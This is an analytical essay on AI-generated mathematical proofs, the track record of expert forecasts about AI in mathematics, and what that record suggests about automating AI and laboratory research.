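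AI results have also caused friction over authorship. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has named no human authors on its results since May, and that Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. David Holmes, who helped write a June declaration on AI and mathematics, points out that authors traditionally also answer questions about a result and take responsibility for its mistakes. Hexagon, a new preprint server, requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand.

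Weinreich wants mathematicians to reject AI altogether. He argues that writing up an argument is an essential step in understanding it, so people who only read and check machine-written proofs will understand less.

### Three replies

One reply is that a certified truth is progress even if nobody can explain it. People can sometimes apply mathematics without knowing why it works, though a writer in Nautilus claims they can't. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they require only that it be true. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. A proof of that hypothesis would give the test a full guarantee, even if nobody could explain the proof, although other reliable tests already exist.

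Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, calls the truth of the Riemann hypothesis "almost the least interesting thing" about the proof, because almost nobody doubted it. Computers had already checked it for 12 trillion zeros. But she also notes that mathematicians expected the unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures to be true, and both turned out false this year. A proof therefore adds more certainty than her remark suggests.

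Defenders can also point out that people have been slow to digest long human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills well over 10,000 journal pages. A delay of months or years would therefore be nothing new. However, the mathematicians who write such proofs normally understand their own parts and can teach them to others. Alpöge hasn't yet mastered Claude's parts, though he intends "to write it properly", according to Hindustan Times.

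The number of proofs is also new. OpenAI released 372 families of results in one day. If each took a specialist two months to digest, one person would need 62 years to digest them all.

The third reply is that AI systems can do much of this work themselves. Most of the accounts of the Riemann proof depended on them, and these systems can also read proofs critically. McBurnett describes an effort by about ninety people and their coding agents to examine a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo. They found 293 false statements and showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

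The evidence on explanation is weaker. Like First Proof's referees, Tao finds that AI systems often cover the hardest step too quickly, and he warns that their prose can be too smooth. An awkward passage or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where they should slow down. Tao learned to think like the mathematician Jean Bourgain by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

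Referees are specialists, so their marks don't show how much other readers would learn. In a better test, doctoral students would read either an AI-written or an expert-written account of the same unfamiliar proof, then try to adapt the argument to a new problem without help.

### Facts and purposes

That test would settle one factual part of the disagreement. Another is whether people understand a proof better by writing it up themselves, as Weinreich believes, than by studying a good explanation. A third is how many new ideas the Riemann proof contains. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the weaker hypothesis, but at first glance thought Alpöge and Claude's proof was completely different.

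The rest concerns what mathematics is for, which experiments can't settle. If AI systems could explain any proof perfectly, Tao's worries about exposition would mostly disappear, but Weinreich would still object, because he values the practice of mathematics for its own sake, as an athlete values playing well. If nobody could ever understand the Riemann proof, someone who wants reliable theorems to use would still call it a success, but it would fall short of Thurston's aim.

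Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that research ends with a correct proof. McBurnett reports that Alpöge himself sees real difficulty in a proof as a sign that mathematicians lack the right concepts. The practical disagreement is over how much of the remaining work people must do. AI systems already do some of the simplifying and generalizing, and they may learn to explain well. But however capable they become, they can't provide acceptance by human mathematicians, because acceptance consists of those mathematicians understanding a result and choosing to use it.

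## How did mathematicians' forecasts fare?

How much explaining will be left for people depends on how quickly AI systems improve, and forecasts of this have a poor record. Since about 2000, mathematicians and AI researchers have made many predictions about what computers would do in mathematics, a few with a date or a probability. The recent predictions that were wrong mostly underestimated progress. Nearly all the predictions were about proving theorems, so they are weaker evidence of how well experts can foresee progress in choosing questions or explaining results.

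### The Brier score

If someone gives an event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, the forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake, since such events should happen one time in ten. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. According to Understanding AI, the superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November, so the forecast's squared error is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If nobody had solved one, the error would have been (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

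A forecaster who gives every event a 50 per cent chance always gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster whose 10 per cent predictions come true one time in ten averages 0.09 on them, but scores 0.81 on each one that comes true. A single bad score can therefore be bad luck.

### The bet on an IMO gold medal

The best-documented forecast about AI and mathematics came from two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In November 2021 they argued about whether an AI system would win a gold medal at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8 per cent and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16 per cent. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal cut-offs. The forecasting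 site Metaculus also gave about 8 per cent at the time, with a median date of 2039.

Christiano gave only 4 per cent to an AI system solving the hardest problem at one of those contests. He defined this as Problem 6, unless Problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra when Problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases Problem 3 counted instead. The rule turned out to matter. In 2024 AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which was algebra, but failed on Problem 3, which was combinatorics. In 2025 Problem 6 was combinatorics, and the gold-medal models failed on it. So this event didn't happen, although AlphaProof would have come close under a simpler rule. (It took days, which would probably have disqualified it anyway.)

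One reader, a former IMO silver medallist who had sat on the jury of another contest, objected that winning a gold medal was much easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem. He pointed to the 2015 IMO, where a specialised program might have scored 35 points without solving the combinatorics question in Problem 6. The gold-medal models of 2025 also scored 35 points without solving Problem 6. He was right about which parts of the exam machines would solve first, although these models weren't specialised programs.

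The table shows how these forecasts and two others fared. Early in 2022 a trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, lowered the market's probability of a gold medal from 58 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI made its forecast before the 2025 contest.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: IMO gold by 2025 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
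| Yudkowsky: IMO gold by 2025 | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Manifold, early 2022: IMO gold by 2025 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| Christiano: hardest IMO problem by 2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Epoch AI: Problem 3 or 6, or a creative solution, in 2025 | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| Superforecasters: another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

Christiano also said in advance how much the result should count. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice his own, a gold medal would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, roughly a doubling of his weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI system had won, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. Some readers thought a doubling was too much for a question neither man had studied for more than a few hours.

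The terms nearly caused a dispute because they came from a public challenge that required developers to release the system openly before the contest, and no gold-medal system of 2025 met that condition. Yudkowsky had waived the condition in 2021, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes. If Christiano had insisted on the condition, his 8 per cent forecast would have scored 0.006 instead of 0.85.

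### Forecasts that missed the date

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sooner than some experts expected. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In a comment that Willison reproduces, Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not". He wrote this in July 2025, two days after the first gold-medal announcement and 16 months before the proof.

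Litt's answer is partly defensible as worded. He was warning people not to read too much into an olympiad score, and he may still be right about what the medals showed. Alpöge also contributed important ideas to the proof, so calling it AI-generated would be a stretch. But anyone who used Litt's answer to predict how long the problem would remain open would have been badly wrong.

Alain Connes went much further in 2000, when he helped to present the Millennium problems. He called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. He set no time limit on this claim, so one solution in which a computer did much of the work is enough to refute it.

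Others expected roughly what happened but thought it would take longer. In September 2025, Kontorovich asked readers to suppose, "optimistically", that within a decade AI systems would be producing new research, and then imagined one that wrote 100 papers a day. Thirteen months later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on a single day. Kontorovich had argued that if even one paper in 100 were wrong, he would have to check them all. Mathematicians have had much the same difficulty with OpenAI's release.

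Kontorovich also thought it reasonable to predict that no leading AI systems would compete at the 2026 IMO, because it would be too easy for them. He was right that the best systems would find it easy, but Huawei and Xiaohongshu submitted solutions for marking. The prediction was wrong if their models count as "leading".

David Bessis came closest on the Riemann hypothesis. In April 2026, he described a scenario in which a two-million-line Lean proof appears within a year. The real proof took seven months and was more than eight times as long. Bessis raised the possibility to discuss its consequences and gave no probability, so his scenario has no Brier score. It still shows that someone outside the AI companies could take the idea seriously well before it happened.

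In 2019 Christian Szegedy predicted that within a decade a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems, and he later changed the date to 2026, according to Deccan Herald's *AI coming for mathematics, too*. His forecast looks better now than it did when he made it. Mediafax reports Timothy Gowers's view that during 2026 AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician, and then to that of a top researcher. However, Gowers wrote in August that language models still didn't seem to be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He argued that if they were, their speed would have led to far more results.

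Tao's other forecasts were more accurate than his guess about the Riemann hypothesis. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, in December 2025, he predicted that within a few years AI systems would sweep through the literature, with thousands of conjectures "suddenly being solved", a few of them high-profile. In its October release ten months later, OpenAI claimed hundreds of solutions rather than thousands, but Tao had allowed a few years.

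Some forecasters have been too optimistic rather than too cautious. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They were wrong by decades, and such failures gave later mathematicians good reason to be sceptical.

### Forecasts that got the order wrong

Some forecasters named a prerequisite that AI systems turned out not to need. Kontorovich wrote that formal libraries would need to grow "by orders of magnitude" before people could do research on top of them. He worried that published mathematics was growing faster than the libraries, so they would never catch up without automation. Alpöge and Claude wrote the missing mathematics themselves instead of waiting for the formal library mathlib to grow. Kontorovich was right that automation would be necessary, but he expected it to translate known mathematics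 before helping to discover more.

Litt's July 2025 list of obstacles to autonomous research included long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards, all of which still caused trouble a year later. The Grothendieck system, for example, lost track of its own warnings and needed people to change its direction. Litt's list, too, described AI systems' difficulties well, but important results arrived before developers had solved them. In some projects, people did the planning, and Lean caught errors that an inconsistent system might have left in a proof.

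Gowers made an early forecast about the order in a 2000 essay, which Kontorovich quotes. He imagined a mathematician talking to a computer "in two to three decades' time". The mathematician asks whether, for large enough N, any set containing a fixed share of the numbers from 1 to N must contain three numbers of the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer says yes, because d can be 0. The mathematician rules this out and rejects the computer's next suggestion as no help at all, but the computer then gives a useful example.

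Gowers was right about the date, since people were having such conversations with chatbots by 2025. He even anticipated a typical mistake, giving his computer a first answer that is correct but misses the point of the question, as most of Aletheia's correct answers to Erdős problems did. But he imagined a computer that would be very helpful without doing anything "particularly clever", whereas AI systems that could solve hard problems arrived within the same thirty years, shortly after ones that could hold a useful conversation.

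### Proving, choosing and explaining

Experts' forecasts about AI's ability to prove theorems were clearly wrong. Their forecasts about its ability to choose questions and explain mathematics may not have been any better, but this is harder to judge because they made fewer testable claims about those skills. Lean can confirm within a day that a theorem has a proof, but no agreed test shows that an AI system has learned to choose good questions.

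In June 2026, The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) listed tasks that AI hadn't yet mastered. Lauren Williams of Harvard gave the example of deciding what to ask. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, she said, but that probably isn't an interesting question. In *AI in mathematics 2026*, kubuondr (2026) suggests that such claims soon became outdated. kubuondr recalls that mathematicians had said seven weeks earlier that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction, and then notes that a Fields medallist left academia for OpenAI on the day he received his medal. His move may show what he expects from AI, but it isn't evidence that AI can choose a direction.

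The forecast that explaining proofs would lag behind finding them has a clearer record, and it has been right so far. James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, expected that understanding it would take time. However, only a few weeks have passed, and AI systems are helping to write the explanations.

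### Forecasts still open

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only for someone at least 75 per cent sure of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose.

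The bet described in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) has unusually precise terms. The papers must be in number theory and meet the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI system may spend up to $100,000 on computing per paper and gets no detailed mathematical guidance. Litt judges the result. In April 2026, AI's chance of success stood at 63 per cent on the bet's prediction market.

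Since then, Claude's August result on zeros of the zeta function has become a plausible candidate. A non-mathematician gave it little more than encouragement. Anthropic says the two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, which probably cost far less than $100,000. But Litt would still have to decide whether the paper was good enough. If AI wins, his implied forecast of at most 25 per cent will score at least 0.56.

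Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, suggests that language models may still lack a "nose" for when an approach is making progress. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it would often reply that it had not answered his question but had reduced it to a narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. A model with broad knowledge and very fast search might succeed without such judgement, so scaling it up might not produce any.

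He expects AI to clear this hurdle, probably quite soon, but thinks it may be harder than earlier ones. He would be confident that a model had cleared it if the model found a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. That solution greatly improved on the best earlier bounds, used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and prompted a burst of new work.

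The Riemann proof might pass this test if Jonathan Keating's first impression of its originality is right. But Gowers also wants a method that looks natural in hindsight, and mathematicians can't judge that until they understand the method. If they come to admire it, they will have to work out how much of it came from Alpöge.

### Claims that are hard to get wrong

Some forecasts are too vague for any event to refute. Decades ago, the logician Paul Cohen thought that computers would replace research mathematicians "at some future time", in the words of The Irish Times' *Will mathematicians be replaced by computers?*. Paul Halmos's opinion that computers had no role in pure mathematics could be refuted, and is now clearly false.

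Tao's most famous forecast falls between the two. AI Beat's *the 2026 prediction* (2026) quotes his 2023 statement that 2026-level AI, "when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author" in research. The date is exact, and AI systems have certainly contributed enough to some papers to count as co-authors. But they also invent references and miss errors, and a defender of the forecast could blame these failures on improper use.

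In August 2026, Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The autumn's results make this look badly wrong as a claim about solving stated problems, but it may still be true of mathematicians' work as a whole.

A precise statement can mislead too. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it didn't expect the techniques behind its zeta-zero result to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This seems to have been correct, because Alpöge and Claude used other methods. But a reader could easily have concluded that a proof was far off, when it was about three months away.

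### Remembered forecasts

Keating told Hindustan Times that he never thought he would see even the weaker hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and Gowers says much the same about one of OpenAI's August results, on a problem in Ramsey theory. Both are probably reporting their earlier views honestly, but they described them only after the results came out. People who expected a result seldom say so afterwards, and nobody can check if they do, while journalists look for experts who are astonished.

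Written forecasts are also a biased sample, because the ones people still quote tend to be spectacular failures or successes. If Christiano's 8 per cent, Epoch AI's 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 10 per cent had been accurate and independent, the chance of all three events happening would have been 1 in 2,500. In a random sample of forecasts, this would be strong evidence that the forecasters were too cautious. Here the evidence is much weaker, because people rarely write about a forecast that an event is unlikely unless the event happens.

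A fairer record would come from asking a fixed group of mathematicians every year the same questions about what AI will be able to do by set dates, and publishing all the answers. Some questions should cover skills missing from past forecasts. For example, the group could estimate the chance that by 2030 experts will rate an AI system's research questions as highly as those in leading journals, without knowing which questions came from the AI.

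## What does the mathematics record imply for automating science and AI research?

AI systems proved hard theorems sooner than forecasters expected, so they may also do other kinds of research sooner than forecasters expect. This would matter most in AI research, because systems that are good at it could help build better ones.

### The argument for transfer

AI systems went from earning gold-medal scores on olympiad problems to working on research-level problems in about a year. Many of the models were general-purpose, so their improvement presumably came from general causes, such as more computing power, better training and more suitable exercises. If developers can supply the same things in another field, AI systems may move from short exercises to open questions in that field at a similar pace.

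An early version of this argument, with numbers, appeared in a comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2023. The commenter wrote that he would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or equally large improvements in method, couldn't close the gap between IMO gold and "transformative" research, given a comparable effort to build data and feedback for particular research tasks. He was almost certainly Paul Christiano, since the replies use his username and ask about his earlier debate with Yudkowsky. He probably wrote the comment in 2023, because he treats a gold medal that year as still possible.

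Christiano based his guess on how long the work takes people. He thought the hardest research problems in mathematics take 100 to 1,000 times as long as an IMO problem, and transformative research lies somewhere in between. At an hour and a half per IMO problem, the hardest research would take 150 to 1,500 hours, or roughly one to nine months of full-time work.

The implied date depends on the rate of progress, which is unknown. If computing power and better methods together gave a tenfold gain each year, a 1,000- to 10,000-fold gain would take three to four years from the July 2025 medals, or until between mid-2028 and mid-2029. With a threefold gain each year, it would take six to eight years.

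Other commenters expected AI to master mathematics but thought this would mean little for other work. A proof assistant lets a system practise by itself, much as programs learned Go by playing against themselves, and those programs could do nothing else. This objection is weaker now that general-purpose models have won the medals. Researchers also use the same agents for mathematics and machine learning. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for both, in which one session ran for over 20 hours without human intervention. But people still supply the question and check the results, and the agents sometimes pursue an unproductive direction for too long.

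### How AI research and laboratory science differ from mathematics

Christiano's condition about data and feedback is easier to meet in some fields than in others.

| | Mathematics | AI research | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | Often minutes, once the proof is in Lean | Minutes to weeks of computing | Often days to years |
| Physical experiments | None | None, but experiments need expensive chips | Usually essential |
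| Clarity of the goal | High for a stated conjecture | High for a score such as training speed, low for many questions about how models behave | Varies, and a drug that works in a dish may fail in patients |
| Ready-made problems | Thousands of published conjectures | Many benchmarks, but few open questions with an agreed test of success | Many open questions, but few that a computer can check |

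AI research has two advantages over laboratory science when it comes to automation. An agent can write code, run an experiment and read the result without any physical lab work. When the goal is a number that a program can compute, the agent can also try many changes and keep those that improve it. Liu notes that systems in which a model proposes mathematical constructions and a program scores them also work best with this kind of goal.

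Agents already do well on such tasks. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which agents beat human experts, for example at optimizing the training of small language models. It also lists AlphaEvolve, which uses a program to test a language model's proposals. AlphaEvolve has improved results in both mathematics and computing, which is direct evidence that one method can work in both fields.

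AI research has no equivalent of Lean. An experiment can mislead because the dataset was too small or the comparison unfair, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Peer review is an unreliable substitute. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. A model trained to satisfy such reviewers would learn from very noisy scores.

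Getting feedback from an experiment also takes more computing time than checking a proof. One experiment in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran for nine hours on three GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. A group of 64 such attempts, as in DeepSeekMath's training, would take about 1,700 GPU-hours. By comparison, one proof checker took about three minutes to check the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

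Laboratory science has these problems and also slower feedback. A better model might choose better experiments, but it can't make cells grow faster. R&D World reports Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6 per cent, compared with 24.7 per cent for Fable 5. The gain is far larger than the margin of error, but the benchmark's name suggests that agents do these tasks at a computer. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how much AI could speed up research that depends on physical experiments.

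### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on AI research that no program can score. They call their method a shadow evaluation, and it has three steps:

1. Researchers with an unpublished paper provide the question it answers, without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper. It can't look up the answer, because the original paper isn't public.
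3. The original authors review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The two research questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPUs and $3,000 for model usage.

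The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But the researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

In the project on tables of data, the agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had more than 100 hours left but never tried another approach. The Grothendieck system also misjudged what its failures meant, but in the opposite direction, and kept looking for better schemes after six had failed.

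The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI reviewers can reliably recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training reward. This experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

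Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, some faults were obvious, such as both papers exceeding the page limit.

The team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30 per cent, so the rejections were not very surprising. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which proved too pessimistic.

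The team then repeated the project on tables of data with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures. These failures don't show that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics, because the model also solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, despite scoring full marks in Cline's olympiad test. GPT-6 Astra would be a better test because it has solved both research lemmas and hard open problems. If it also wrote poor papers, that would be evidence that its mathematical ability doesn't transfer easily.

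### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies can observe far more AI research than outsiders can, but they have a commercial interest in how it is perceived. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

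Some interventions may have been minor, and some of the agents might have succeeded without them. But researchers probably give agents tasks they expect the agents to handle, so the figure may make research as a whole look easier to automate than it is. OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of growing dangers at the same time and called for a voluntary slowdown, so the company's motives aren't purely promotional.

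Anthropic publishes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates work from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (AI working alone). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but none of the work reached level 5.

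Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A threshold can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all over the threshold.

Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't measure speed. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now take none. The other tasks would still take 74 per cent, so the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. But the 1.35 figure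 leaves out AI's help with the other tasks, and Anthropic says that AI at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work.

Estimates of the total effect vary. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, infers that coding agents have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and says that others at METR disagree with him. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated their output at about four times the normal level, according to gentic.news. Such estimates deserve caution. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because it is hard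 to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Higher output per researcher also won't necessarily speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments need computing power as well as people. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

One of Anthropic's figures concerns judgement, the skill that seemed weakest in both the Grothendieck project and the rejected papers. The company compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with a person's. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If the measurement is sound, AI systems are improving at this skill, but choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing or abandoning a project.

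### When better AI speeds up AI research

Kirgis and colleagues describe a report by Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute that separates "narrow" AI capabilities from "broad" ones and considers what happens if only the narrow ones speed up. The distinction matters for any feedback loop in which AI systems help build their successors.

Suppose a new generation of AI takes ten months to build. People spend one of those months choosing research directions, and AI can speed up the other nine months of work. If each generation halves the time that work takes, successive generations take 10, 5.5, 3.25 and about 2.1 months, but never less than one. If AI also halved the time spent choosing directions, the times would be 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 months, and any number of generations would arrive within 20 months. This can't happen in practice, because chips and experiments take time,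 but it shows why some people expect explosive progress once AI can do every part of the research.

The slower loop is still almost ten times as fast as the original process. AI systems could therefore greatly speed up AI research while people still choose its direction. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

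### What one precedent can predict

The lag in mathematics is hard to turn into a date for AI research, because nobody knows which milestone in AI research corresponds to a gold medal in a mathematics competition. If it was beating experts on tasks with a fixed score, which agents did in several experiments reported in 2026, then with a one-year lag, agents would give good answers to open-ended questions in 2027. If it was reproducing published results, that date would be earlier. If it is a skill that agents still lack, the lag hasn't started yet.

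We also can't tell from a single case how much the lag varies between fields. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, decades before AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. That computer could only play chess, so general-purpose models are a better guide to what comes next. But people may be choosing mathematics as the precedent because progress there was unusually fast.

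The record in mathematics gives good reason to expect rapid progress on AI research questions that somebody has already stated and a program can score. It provides much less evidence about how well AI can choose research directions, because people did much of that in mathematics. It also can't show how long laboratory experiments will take.

It is therefore reasonable to disagree about how much AI research will speed up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that participants in a July 2025 expert workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. The report still recommends preparing now, because the resulting systems could pose extreme risks.

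Repeated shadow evaluations would give AI research a record of its own. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. If authors begin to accept agents' papers during 2027, the lag in mathematics was a good guide. If agents reach top scores on benchmarks but authors keep rejecting their papers for poor judgement, the gap between posed problems and open-ended research is wider in AI research than the lag in mathematics suggested.
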